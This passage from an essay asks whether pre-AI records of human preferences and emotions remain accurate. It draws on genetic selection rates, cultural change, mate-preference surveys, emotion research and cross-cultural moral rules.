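But a disposition can be real and stable and still give little guidance. The child who hated violence may hate it just as much at forty, and be either a pacifist or a supporter of a strong police force. An AI system could not infer from the hatred of violence alone which policy that adult wants.

Polls record how people express their values, and both sides expect that to change, so polling people at various ages would not settle whether values change, although one reader of Ammann's essay thought it would. Evidence about the underlying dispositions would be more useful. If inherited traits or the aversion to harm changed appreciably in the decades before AI, old records are out of date even where the defender most needs them to be current. If those dispositions stayed stable while surveys recorded rapid changes in moral opinion, both sides are right about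 different things, and the usefulness of old records depends on how many of people's choices the stable dispositions explain. If experiments show that media or AI can change what people feel within a few years, as well as what they say and choose, then slow evolution offers much less protection than the defender supposes.

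## How fast inherited traits can change

Animal breeders use a short equation to predict how much a herd will change in one generation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a generation's average and the average of those members who become parents, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², here covers only the genetic effects that parents reliably pass on, and R is the change in the next generation's average. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that grow a kilogram more wool than average, and heritability is 0.3, their lambs will grow about 0.3 kilograms more than the old average.

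Nobody picks human parents this way, but selection occurs whenever people with more of a trait have more or fewer children. Suppose people have two children on average, and 0.1 more for each standard deviation increase in a trait. The selection differential is 0.1/2, or 0.05 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the average moves by 0.015 standard deviations a generation, or 0.0005 standard deviations a year if a generation lasts 30 years. This is the slowest rate of drift in the survey example above, at which the age of the old surveys mattered less than their sampling error. An attitude that moves by 0.03 standard deviations a year changes sixty times as fast.

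If everybody carries the same genes for a trait, selection cannot change it until mutation supplies variation. This limit applies to the universal mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides describe, but not to traits in which people differ for genetic reasons, which include many values.

Researchers estimate such differences by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on a scale of conservatism and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is roughly twice the gap, or 0.4. Twin studies find heritabilities of about that size for political views, and they also find genetic influence on religiosity and moral intuitions. Inherited values can therefore differ from person to person. With a heritability of 0.4, genes alone would make two randomly chosen people differ by about 0.7 standard deviations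 on average. Selection at the rate in the worked case would take about 1,400 years to shift the population average that far. For an AI system that serves individuals, differences between neighbours may therefore be a bigger problem than evolution since the record was made.

### Measured rates of selection

Geneticists can measure selection with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) computed a score for schooling from about 620,000 points in the genome. Among 109,120 Icelanders, each standard deviation of the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men, mostly because high scorers started families later. The researchers calculated from these figures that the average score should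 fall by 0.0104 standard deviations a decade. They observed a fall of 0.0122 a decade among people born since 1940, which is consistent with the prediction given the margin of error. For births between 1910 and 1990, they estimated a fall of about 0.010 a decade.

The score explains only 3.74% of the differences in Icelanders' schooling, so it misses most of the genetic influence. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component is falling by 0.028 of its own standard deviations a decade, assuming that all the relevant genes together explain 30% of the differences and that the unmeasured ones affect family size in the same way. One standard deviation of that component corresponds to about 0.55 (√0.3) standard deviations of schooling. Genetic change alone would then lower schooling by about 0.0015 standard deviations a year, which is three times the rate in the worked case and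 a twentieth of the rate for the fast-moving attitude.

Even at this rate, old surveys stay fairly accurate. Over fifteen years the change produces an error of 0.023, and adding the sampling error of the pooled surveys brings the total to 0.025. Today's smaller survey has a sampling error of 0.032, before counting any AI influence. Schooling is not a value, but Kong and colleagues suspect that their score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which is closer to one.

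Results from other countries are similar. Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He tested scores for seven traits and found clear evidence of selection on only one, schooling. He estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about 1.5 months per generation. If schooling varies as much in the United States as in Iceland, where the standard deviation is about 3.5 years, the decline is roughly 0.0012 standard deviations a year. Beauchamp warns against projecting the figure beyond one generation.

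*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) analyzes genetic scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people in Britain. Several average scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who joined the study may explain part of the change. PsyPost reports an American estimate that the average genetic score for cognitive performance is falling by 0.055 standard deviations a generation.

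Ancient DNA lets researchers track genetic change over a much longer period. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. Earlier studies of this kind had found a couple of dozen at most.

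The researchers also tested 563 sets of genetic associations with modern traits and found consistent evidence of selection in 44. The genetic scores for the twelve traits they highlight changed by between 0.63 and 1.80 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The score for skin colour changed most, towards lighter skin, while the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 and the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74. Because these twelve stood out from hundreds of others, a typical trait probably changed less.

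| Scores | Period | Change in standard deviations of the score, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve highlighted traits, West Eurasia (Akbari and colleagues) | Past 10,000 years | 0.00006 to 0.00018 |
| Schooling, Iceland (Kong and colleagues) | Births from 1910 to 1990 | 0.001 |
| Several traits, Britain (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui) | 30 years of births | About 0.0017 |
| Cognitive performance, United States (PsyPost) | One generation of 30 years | About 0.0018 |

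The recent rates are around ten times the ancient ones, partly because reversals cancel out in long averages. For example, a variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9% of gene copies in West Eurasia between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3%. Its frequency moved about fifteen percentage points in total, but a long average reflects only the net rise of about three. Similarly, the score for schooling rose over the long run but fell in twentieth-century Iceland. AI researchers would be using records that are decades old, so the faster recent rates are the relevant ones for them.

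The ancient scores can't be read as a history of human character. There was no schooling in the Stone Age, and the variants now linked to years of schooling may have spread because of some other effect they had. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. The review *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* also reports that studies conflict on selection for schooling and income. None of the twelve highlighted scores measures fear, tenderness or the aversion to harm, so the case for slow change in those dispositions rests on the equation and on the rates found for other traits.

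### Culture moves faster, though not always fast

The difference in pace between cultural and biological change is hard to measure. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of change look faster over short intervals, so he compared rates over intervals of the same length. Over one year, a typical artefact dimension changes by 2.2% and a typical animal dimension by 1.4%. Over 1,000 years, the figures are 42% and 6%, and the cultural rate is nearly six times the biological one.

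The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues reached a different result for modern culture. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes how they tracked features of 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles. Fashions came and went, but the averages moved slowly, at about the same rate as the bodies of Darwin's finches and several moths and snails. Biologists had studied these animals because they might evolve quickly.

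Perreault objected that the animals in the comparison reproduce about once a year, whereas the useful question is how fast a species with human-length generations would evolve. Leroi accepts that even the slowest-changing cultural objects change faster than human biology, according to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). So their disagreement does not undermine the premise that inherited human traits change more slowly than culture. Neither team measured values, so the size of the gap for them remains unknown, and Perreault says it is unclear how far his findings extend to social norms.

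Some cultural traditions also last a long time. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths have made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years. An old record of a cultural value may therefore still be accurate. But culture can change abruptly, so a long stable period offers less assurance than it would for a genetically inherited trait.

### The same genes in a new environment

Behaviour can change quickly even when genes change slowly. A conditional disposition can be described by a curve, which biologists call a reaction norm, showing how a person would behave in each environment. Genes shape the curve, and the environment determines where on it a person ends up. If everyone's environment changes at once, everyone can move along the curve within a single lifetime, without any genetic change.

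For example, the number of children per woman has more than halved worldwide since the 1960s, or in about two generations. At the rate in the worked case, selection would have moved the average by 0.03 standard deviations in that time, which is 0.06 of a child even if the standard deviation were two children. Selection also can't explain the fall because it favors higher birth rates, since people who inherit a tendency to have more children pass it on to more children.

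A better explanation is that people inherit sexual desire and tenderness towards babies rather than a wish for a particular number of children. Those dispositions tend to produce large families where contraception is scarce and many children die young, but they can produce one child or none where contraception is easy to get, most children survive and women spend longer in education.

Natural selection can evidently act quickly on a trait as closely tied to family size as women's age at first birth. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review article, describes a historical Canadian population with a stable environment and a strong custom of large families, in which this age fell by about three years over 140 years in response to selection. If ages at first birth had a standard deviation of four years, the change was about 0.005 standard deviations a year, ten times the rate in the worked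 case.

In the late twentieth century, women in Europe and the United States began having children much later, even though natural selection still favoured early births. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* treats this as evidence that cultural, economic and social influences can override natural selection. The Estonian estimates cover only people who had children, so they may understate how strongly selection favours early births.

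High heritability does not prevent this kind of change either, because it does not limit how far the average can move when people's environments change. Intelligence test scores are strongly heritable, yet they rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, according to a meta-analysis cited by Kong and colleagues. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, amounts to about 0.02 standard deviations a year, close to the speed of the fast-moving attitude. Many researchers attribute it to changes in social conditions and technology. Kong and colleagues estimate that the genetic decline in Iceland would lower scores by 0.3 points a decade. If the same decline had occurred where the tests were given, genes would have lowered scores by about 1.4 points over the period, while the environment raised them by more than 15.

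The example weakens the inference from stable genes to stable behaviour, although test performance is not a preference and an emotion such as fear may respond less to schooling and technology. Anyone who relies on old records has to show that the environment has little effect on how a disposition is expressed, or correct for that effect.

Researchers can sometimes correct for a change in environment. Records from before AI cover farms and cities, rich and poor countries, and wartime and peace. If these settings are varied enough, researchers could estimate part of the curve relating environment to behavior, then use it to predict how people with the same dispositions would behave today. But customs also differ between places, which could distort the estimate. And no old record shows how people respond to a machine that is always available, remembers their secrets and never gets tired of them,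 so predictions about that environment would have to extrapolate beyond the data.

### When people can edit the traits

The argument so far assumes that AI influences people only through their surroundings. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, could make that assumption false by speeding up genetic engineering, drug design and neuroscience. Within decades of its arrival, people might be able to change drives that took millions of years to evolve. Parents might well try to prevent psychopathy, and a society tired of war might try to weaken hostility towards outsiders.

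If AI systems then learned what the altered people wanted and helped them get it, they would create a feedback loop. Each generation could approve of the next change, even if its grandparents would have found the resulting values repellent. Because children would inherit the genetic changes, later generations might not return to the earlier values on their own.

Present methods of changing inherited traits are much weaker. Companies already offer to rank embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by polygenic score. The likely gain is easy to estimate, because the best of ten embryos will score about 1.54 standard deviations above the ten embryos' average, and brothers and sisters have half the genetic variance of the wider population. If a score explains a share r² of the differences in a trait, the expected gain is

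1.54 × √(r²/2).

With the Icelandic schooling score, the gain from choosing among ten embryos is 0.21 standard deviations, or about nine months of school. A score that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain. These figures optimistically assume that all ten embryos could become healthy babies and that the score works as well within families as between them. If 1% of births involved such a choice, the population's average would move by 0.002 standard deviations a generation, about a seventh of the change in the worked case. If every birth did, it would move by 0.21, fourteen times the change in the worked case. So embryo selection is no great threat to the value of old records as evidence at present, but it could become one if it became common and parents selected for temperament.

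Editing genes directly could in principle change traits faster than natural selection. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant of the gene CCR5 that protects against HIV rose from about 2% to 8% of gene copies over some 4,000 years. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose CCR5 gene he had edited when they were embryos, to try to give them similar protection. Behavioural traits are much harder to engineer because so many genes affect each one. For the scores linked to intelligence tests, income and schooling, Akbari and colleagues had to exclude between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from their analysis before the evidence of selection disappeared. An engineer who wanted to make people kinder would also need to know which variants affect kindness and what else those variants do.

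Drugs don't have these limits, and they work on adults. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, already reduces appetite, one of the oldest drives. If a tenth of a population took a drug that weakened some drive by one standard deviation, the population's average for that drive would immediately fall by 0.1 standard deviations. Selection would take 200 years to produce the same change in the worked case. Unlike the effect of a genetic edit, the drug's effect would fade if people stopped taking it.

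If AI-designed drugs or gene edits become common, records from before AI will describe dispositions that many people no longer have. People could still use those records to see how much their dispositions differ from their ancestors' and to judge whether they intended the change.

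## How constant preferences and emotions are across cultures and decades

Behaviour can change quickly even when genes change slowly, so anyone relying on old records of preferences and emotions needs direct evidence that these have stayed the same. Most of the research instead compares countries at a single time, and similarity between countries doesn't establish constancy over time. For example, people in nearly every country carry mobile phones in 2026, but almost nobody did in 1980. A survey of forty countries in 2026 would find very similar phone use and miss the change since 1980.

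Comparisons between countries give some indirect evidence about change over time. Uganda and Sweden differ in income, religion and schooling by more than most countries change in thirty years. If people in both want the same thing, these differences probably have little effect on that preference, and similar changes within one country should have little effect too. This inference fails for influences that reach all countries at once, as chatbots do. A survey that finds the same preferences everywhere in 2026 therefore can't rule out that AI has changed them in the same way everywhere.

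### What people want in a partner

The best-documented preferences are those for a long-term partner, because researchers have reused one questionnaire since 1939. They are also a fair test of the argument from stable traits. A person's choice of partner affects how many children they have, so natural selection has had ample opportunity to shape these preferences.

In *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), the psychologist David Buss tested two predictions on more than 10,000 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women must go through nine months of pregnancy to have a child, so he expected them to care more than men about a partner's resources. A woman's fertility depends heavily on her age, so he expected men to care more than women about youth and looks. Women put more weight than men on good financial prospects in 36 of the 37 samples, and men put more weight than women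 on good looks in 34. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence highest.

*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2020) draws on an in-person survey of 14,399 people in 2016. Participants rated their ideal partner on five traits, each from 1 to 7. The table gives differences between the sexes in standard deviations.

| Trait | Women's average | Men's average | Who wants more of it | Range across countries |
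|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | Women, by 0.12 | Women by 0.23 (United States) to men by 0.06 (Uganda) |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | Women, by 0.09 | Women by 0.29 (Belgium) to men by 0.10 (Hungary) |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | Women, by 0.12 | Women by 0.35 (China) to men by 0.04 (Algeria) |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | Men, by 0.27 | Women by 0.07 (China) to men by 0.50 (Brazil) |
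| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | Women, by 0.30 | Women by 0.12 (Spain) to women by 0.56 (China) |

Men and women rank the five traits in the same order, and the differences between them are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations means that when one woman and one man are chosen at random, the woman wants a richer partner than the man does about 58% of the time. A statistical model guessed people's sex from all five preferences correctly 63% of the time, but always guessing "woman" would have been right for 55% of this sample. An AI system can therefore infer little about an individual even from a sex difference that holds almost everywhere.

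Buss gathered his data in the 1980s, so the two surveys show that neither difference changed direction over about thirty years. They can't show whether the averages moved, because Buss asked how important each quality was, while Walter and colleagues asked how much of it the ideal partner would have. The samples are also less varied than the number of countries suggests. Half of the people surveyed in 2016 were 25 or younger, and most were well educated and lived in large cities.

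### Do these preferences depend on social conditions?

The psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argue instead that the sex differences arise because people want partners who suit the roles that society gives to men and women. A woman who expects to depend on her husband's wages has good reason to care about them, and women should care less as their own opportunities improve. If they are right, preferences from 1960 are out of date wherever women's position has changed since. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found smaller sex differences in more equal countries, in the preferred age of a partner and in how highly people ranked earning capacity.

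Later studies of stated preferences have mostly failed to confirm that sex differences shrink as equality grows. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, put Buss's questions to about 3,000 people in 36 countries. They ran twelve tests of the claim, and none gave a significant result. Neighbouring countries share much of their culture and so are not independent cases, and the analysis corrected for this. Without the correction, one test was significant, but twelve independent tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. Walter and colleagues tried six measures of equality and found a link with preferences for only one, which concerned financial prospects.

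A country's level of equality was clearly linked to the age of people's actual partners, though hardly at all to their stated ideals. On average, women's partners were 2.4 years older than they were and men's were 2.3 years younger, but couples were closer in age in more equal countries. An AI system trained on marriage records would therefore pick up more change than one trained on questionnaires. The survey did not ask what age of partner people preferred, so the age gaps may partly reflect who was available.

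*Young adults' partner preferences and parents' in-law preferences* (Locke, Mastor and colleagues, 2020) gives Eagly and Wood more support. In this study, 2,071 students in eight countries ranked qualities in a possible spouse, and 1,851 of their parents ranked the same qualities in a son- or daughter-in-law. Kindness generally came top, and intelligence and health were in the top four. But the differences between what people wanted in a husband and in a wife varied across countries and decades in line with men's and women's economic positions. The use of rankings may matter. Eagly and Wood's result on earning capacity and the one positive test in Zhang and colleagues' study also came from rankings. People who rate qualities one at a time can call them all important, but people who rank them have to place money above or below kindness.

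Locke and colleagues also found that students cared more than their parents about exciting, attractive partners, and less about healthy, religious ones. Rankings that young people made in 1984, when the parents were young themselves, suggested that differences between generations could not explain most of this disagreement. People seem to want different things in a spouse than in a child's spouse. Old records of young people may therefore describe today's young people better than one would expect from comparing today's young and old.

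### Scarce partners and combined preferences

Preferences also vary with the number of available partners. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2021), in *Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios*, used the 2016 survey to test whether the scarcer sex is choosier, using five measures of the ratio of men to women. On all five, men were less demanding about looks relative to women where men were more numerous. For financial prospects, the expected pattern appeared on all five measures when the researchers compared people's ideals with the financial prospects of the other sex in their country, but on only two when they used the raw ideals.

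People seem disposed to adjust what they want in a partner to the ratio of men to women, which may help explain the odd result from China. China has a large surplus of young men, and it is the country where women demanded slightly more attractiveness than men did. War, migration or sex-selective abortion can change the ratio within a generation, and stated preferences could change with it.

The data come from a single year and show only a correlation. Walter and colleagues point out that people may have evolved to respond to scarcity, or may copy the preferences of others who succeed in finding partners. If the response evolved, a researcher who knows the old and new sex ratios could try to adjust an old record for the difference. If people copy one another, their preferences depend on whom they copy, which media and AI could both influence.

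Kindness showed no such pattern. One reason may be that its average was already above 6 on a 7-point scale, which leaves little room for scores to vary or increase. This limit may also make kindness look more constant than it is.

Constancy might also lie in how people combine their preferences. Nobody meets a partner who satisfies all of them, so people have to weigh one shortfall against another. Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, compared eight models of how they do this. In the most successful one, a potential partner is more appealing the closer they are to the ideal:

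distance = √[(p₁ − t₁)² + … + (pₙ − tₙ)²].

Here p₁ is how much of the first trait a person wants and t₁ is how much the potential partner has. Suppose somebody's ideal is 6 for kindness and 5 for wealth. A partner who scores exactly that is at distance 0, and one who scores 7 on both is at a distance of about 2.2. This model therefore ranks the first partner higher, whereas adding up the scores would rank the second higher, by 14 to 11.

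The researchers simulated populations that followed each rule and checked which came closest to the real couples in the survey. They did not observe people choosing partners. If the best-matching rule is universal, it is a better candidate for a lasting disposition than any particular preference. The rule alone would be of limited use, because an AI system would still need to know people's ideals, which can change.

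### What changed between 1939 and 2008

The longest comparison over time comes from the United States. In *A half century of mate preferences*, Buss, Shackelford and colleagues (2001) compared six samples of 120 to 1,496 people who answered the same questionnaire between 1939 and 1996. Both sexes came to care more about looks, love and money, and men's interest in a partner's domestic skills fell sharply. Men and women also came to rank the qualities they wanted in a partner more similarly, and their rankings were most alike in 1996.

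Chastity, which the questionnaire defines as having no previous experience of sexual intercourse, fell furthest. According to Live Science's *What Modern Men Want in Women*, it ranked above intelligence as a quality in women in 1939, but by 2008 both sexes put it last. Our World in Data's *What men and women want in marriage* shows love in first place for both sexes in 2008, and good health lower than before. The drop in health seems to count against the view that evolved preferences stay constant, since a preference for health should be among the most deeply rooted. But a quality can fall in a ranking simply because others have risen, so people may care about health as much as ever.

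Locke and colleagues cite the American data as evidence that the sex difference over money shrank during this half-century, while other psychologists cite the same data as evidence that it largely persisted. Buss and colleagues report that both sexes came to care more about money, especially men, which suggests that the gap narrowed but did not reverse. According to PsyPost, Jens Bech-Sørensen and Thomas Pollet found a similar result when they repeated a 1994 study of twelve preferences about twenty years later. The sex differences were somewhat smaller, but the overall pattern was the same.

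*Chinese mate preferences* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared 500 people from four cities in 1983 with 1,060 people from Shanghai in 2008. Participants rated each quality in a mate from 0 (unimportant) to 3 (indispensable). Its data can be used to estimate how far preferences drifted, measured in standard deviations. The yearly rates below are the total change divided by 25.

| Quality | Change among men | Per year | Change among women | Per year |
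|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chastity | −0.91 | 0.036 | −1.38 | 0.055 |
| Good financial prospects | +0.26 | 0.010 | +0.87 | 0.035 |
| Good looks | −0.34 | 0.014 | −0.25 | 0.010 |
| Mutual attraction and love | +0.18 | 0.007 | +0.23 | 0.009 |

The weight on chastity fell faster than the fastest drift in the survey example at the start, 0.03 a year. At the rate it fell among women, answers averaging fifteen years old would be off by 0.83 standard deviations. Even the weight on love, the steadiest of the four, changed more than ten times as fast as natural selection would change a trait in the worked case. In fifteen years it would drift by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, far more than the pooled surveys' sampling error of 0.01.

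These rates are rough. With samples of this size, each total change has a sampling error of about 0.08, so the shift in love may be close to zero. The 2008 group was also about three years older and came from one city. Some results look too large to be purely cultural. Among men, the weight on ambition and industriousness fell by 1.92 standard deviations while the weight on money rose. That drop may partly reflect a change in how people understood the translated phrase.

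The results also depend on the measure. In a ranking task given to the same people, physical attractiveness rose by about half a standard deviation among men, even though the rating of good looks fell. Slovic's gamblers contradicted themselves in a similar way when they chose between bets and then priced them. A researcher who used only one of the two tasks would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

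The sex differences over looks and resources that Chang and colleagues describe as invariant kept their direction but changed in size. In both 1983 and 2008, women cared more than men about a partner's finances, but the gap grew from 0.48 to 1.21 standard deviations. The researchers note that incomes in China had become much more unequal, which made a partner's earnings matter more. Over the same period, the gap over good looks shrank from 0.63 to 0.48. A system trained on the 1983 answers would have correctly predicted which sex cared more about money in 2008 but badly underestimated the difference.

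Changes in one country also don't reliably predict changes in another. *Measuring Mate Preferences*, by Boxer, Noonan and Whelan, found that over 25 years Americans came to care more about a partner's desire for home and children. In China, the importance placed on the same quality fell by 0.47 standard deviations among men and 0.35 among women. An average of the two countries could look stable even though preferences had changed in both.

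A much larger dataset now exists for future comparisons. *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences from 117,293 participants* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in 45 languages that reached people in 175 countries, though only 97 of these had at least 30 participants. In one task, people divided 30 points among six qualities in a partner, which directly recorded the trade-offs they made. The survey ran from April to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and also recorded participants' daily time on social media.

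The survey shows what people in many places wanted at one time, so it can only help measure change if somebody repeats it. A repeat would have to deal with the original's weaknesses: most participants answered online, women outnumbered men two to one, and only 61% of people finished. Even then, it would measure how much people want an attractive partner but not what they find attractive, which television may be able to change.

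### Are emotions the same everywhere?

The argument from stable traits relies on emotions even more than on preferences. Panksepp's seven emotional systems and Yudkowsky's list of universal feelings both rest on the assumption that people everywhere have the same emotions, which psychologists have debated for decades.

The basic-emotion view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that evolution gave people a small set of emotions such as anger, fear and disgust, each with a typical facial expression and bodily response. The constructed-emotion view, whose best-known defender is Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that people inherit more general feelings, which range from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to agitated. On this view, the brain uses concepts learned from others to turn these feelings into particular emotions. For example, the same racing heart can be dread before an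 exam or excitement before a wedding. Barrett accepts that people inherit defensive reactions such as freezing, but she denies that a single inherited state lies behind every use of the word "fear".

In the late 1960s, Ekman visited the Fore of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had seen few outsiders. They heard short stories, such as one about the death of a child, and picked the photographed face that fitted each one. Their choices mostly matched those of Westerners, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Critics reply that the stories and the short list of faces made the expected answers much easier to pick.

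A 2014 study led by Maria Gendron and co-written by Barrett removed much of that help. The researchers asked Americans and Himba people in remote north-western Namibia to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles by emotion. The Americans' piles roughly followed the supposedly universal categories, but the Himba's did not. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups' piles moved closer to those categories, though large differences remained. This is good evidence against universal recognition of posed faces, but weaker evidence about what the Himba feel, because people can feel fear without sorting photographs of wide-eyed faces into the same pile.

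The best recent evidence on the other side does not rely on posed faces. In 2021 a team led by Alan Cowen used machine learning to identify sixteen kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, along with the situation in each video. Particular expressions tended to accompany particular situations, such as awe with fireworks and triumph with sport. About 70% of this pattern was common to twelve regions of the world. But the software was trained on faces that people had labelled with English emotion words, so it may have sorted the world's faces as those people would. The videos also come from the internet age, when people in all twelve regions could watch one another, and they cannot show whether expressions have stayed constant over time.

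Evidence from languages supports a position between the two views. In a 2019 study of 2,474 languages, Joshua Jackson and colleagues looked for cases in which one word covers two emotions. Persian has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. They took such overlaps as a sign that speakers see the two emotions as similar. Which emotions shared a word varied a great deal between language families, and nearby families had more similar patterns, which suggests that people borrow ideas about emotion from their neighbours. But in every family, the main distinctions were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions and between calm and agitated ones. Many of these families have been separate for thousands of years, so these broad distinctions have probably lasted, or different peoples have kept rediscovering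 them.

### Emotions in ancient texts

Only one of these lines of research uses ancient records. In 2024 Juha Lahnakoski and colleagues analysed Neo-Assyrian texts, written in what is now Iraq and its surroundings between 934 and 612 BC. They counted how often words for emotions appeared near words for parts of the body, and used the counts to map where in the body each emotion seemed to belong. They compared these maps with ones from modern studies, in which people colour in the parts of a body outline where they feel an emotion.

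Some of the maps are easy to recognise, such as the Assyrian one that links love to the heart. Others are strange, since the texts link happiness to the liver, and anger to the feet where people today report it in the upper body and hands. These differences may be only figures of speech. English speakers say they have "cold feet" when they are nervous about a wedding, and a scribe who wrote of a shining liver may have felt just what a happy person feels today. The two kinds of map also measure different things, as the ancient maps record which words scribes put together and the modern ones record what people say they feel. The texts are therefore good evidence that people wrote about recognisable emotions more than 2,600 years ago, though they are weak evidence that the feelings themselves were the same.

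An AI system that learns from old texts would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the basic-emotion view is right, anger in a letter from 1950 is the same emotion as anger now, and the system mainly has to learn what provokes it today. If emotions are constructed, the word "anger" may have covered a different range of experiences in 1950. People would then inherit little more than a tendency to seek pleasant states and avoid unpleasant ones, and old records of more specific emotions could become outdated as people's concepts changed. AI could also influence emotions even though humans evolve slowly, because people who describe their feelings to a chatbot may learn new concepts from its replies.

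## How constant aversion to harm and shared moral rules are

The argument from stable traits also relies on an aversion to harming others and on moral rules that people everywhere accept. Either could be constant in one respect and variable in others. A rule against stealing has a *scope*, the set of people whose property it protects. It may have *exceptions*, such as for a starving man who takes bread. It also has a *weight*, which determines what people do when the rule conflicts with something else they care about, such as loyalty to a brother who stole. Two societies can agree that stealing is wrong but disagree about all three, so a record of the rule alone is a poor guide to what either society would accept.

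### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for shared moral rules in anthropologists' writings. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every society to consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

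They tested this on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of detailed descriptions of how different peoples live. The societies span six regions of the world, and each has at least 1,200 pages of material. From these the researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two researchers recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, went through the paragraphs they found relevant. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as respecting property.

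The archive suits the argument from stable traits because about half of the sources date from 1967 or earlier and none is later than 2009. But Curry and colleagues pooled three centuries of writing, so they cannot show whether any society changed its rules in that time.

The coders also needed only one paragraph praising a behaviour to count a society as having the rule, and they counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as praise. Those phrases sound approving, which makes a favourable result more likely. For fairness, the coders found evidence in only nine societies. Even if those nine were a random sample, finding no exception among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 28% of all societies condemning fair division. For property, which had evidence from 54 societies, the limit is about 5%. On the other hand, a missing rule often reflects a thin record,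 since the coders found more of the rules in societies with more paragraphs.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words and phrases for each rule, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and the computer counted them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the hand-coded societies to work out which word counts indicated that a rule was present. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

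| Rule | Hand coding, 60 societies (Curry and colleagues) | Word counts, same 60 (Alfano and colleagues) | Word counts, all 256 (Alfano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Help group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocate | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Be brave | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Defer to superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Divide fairly | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respect property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

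The computer flagged too many paragraphs. It flagged 579 from the original societies for family values, but human coders had found only 138, and just 110 of those were among the 579. The jump for bravery is partly due to the word list, which also covered generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the true percentages are probably similar in the new and original societies, since the word counts hardly differ between them. Differences between regions were also small.

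That is reasonable evidence that people in most places talk about these matters. But a word count cannot distinguish praise from blame, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. They mention the passage in Matthew's gospel where Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father, which would score as highly for family as a sermon on honouring one's parents. So the evidence that people approve of the seven behaviours still comes mainly from the 60 hand-coded societies.

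Neither method captures whom a rule protects. Stealing an enemy's cattle was "an exploit to be proud of" among the Bedouin, according to one ethnography that Alfano and colleagues quote. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, the relatives of young men who robbed another village's gardens thought it a good joke. Even a slaveholder could sincerely believe in respect for property. Curry and colleagues note that societies with property rights differed in who could own what, and that some people owned other people.

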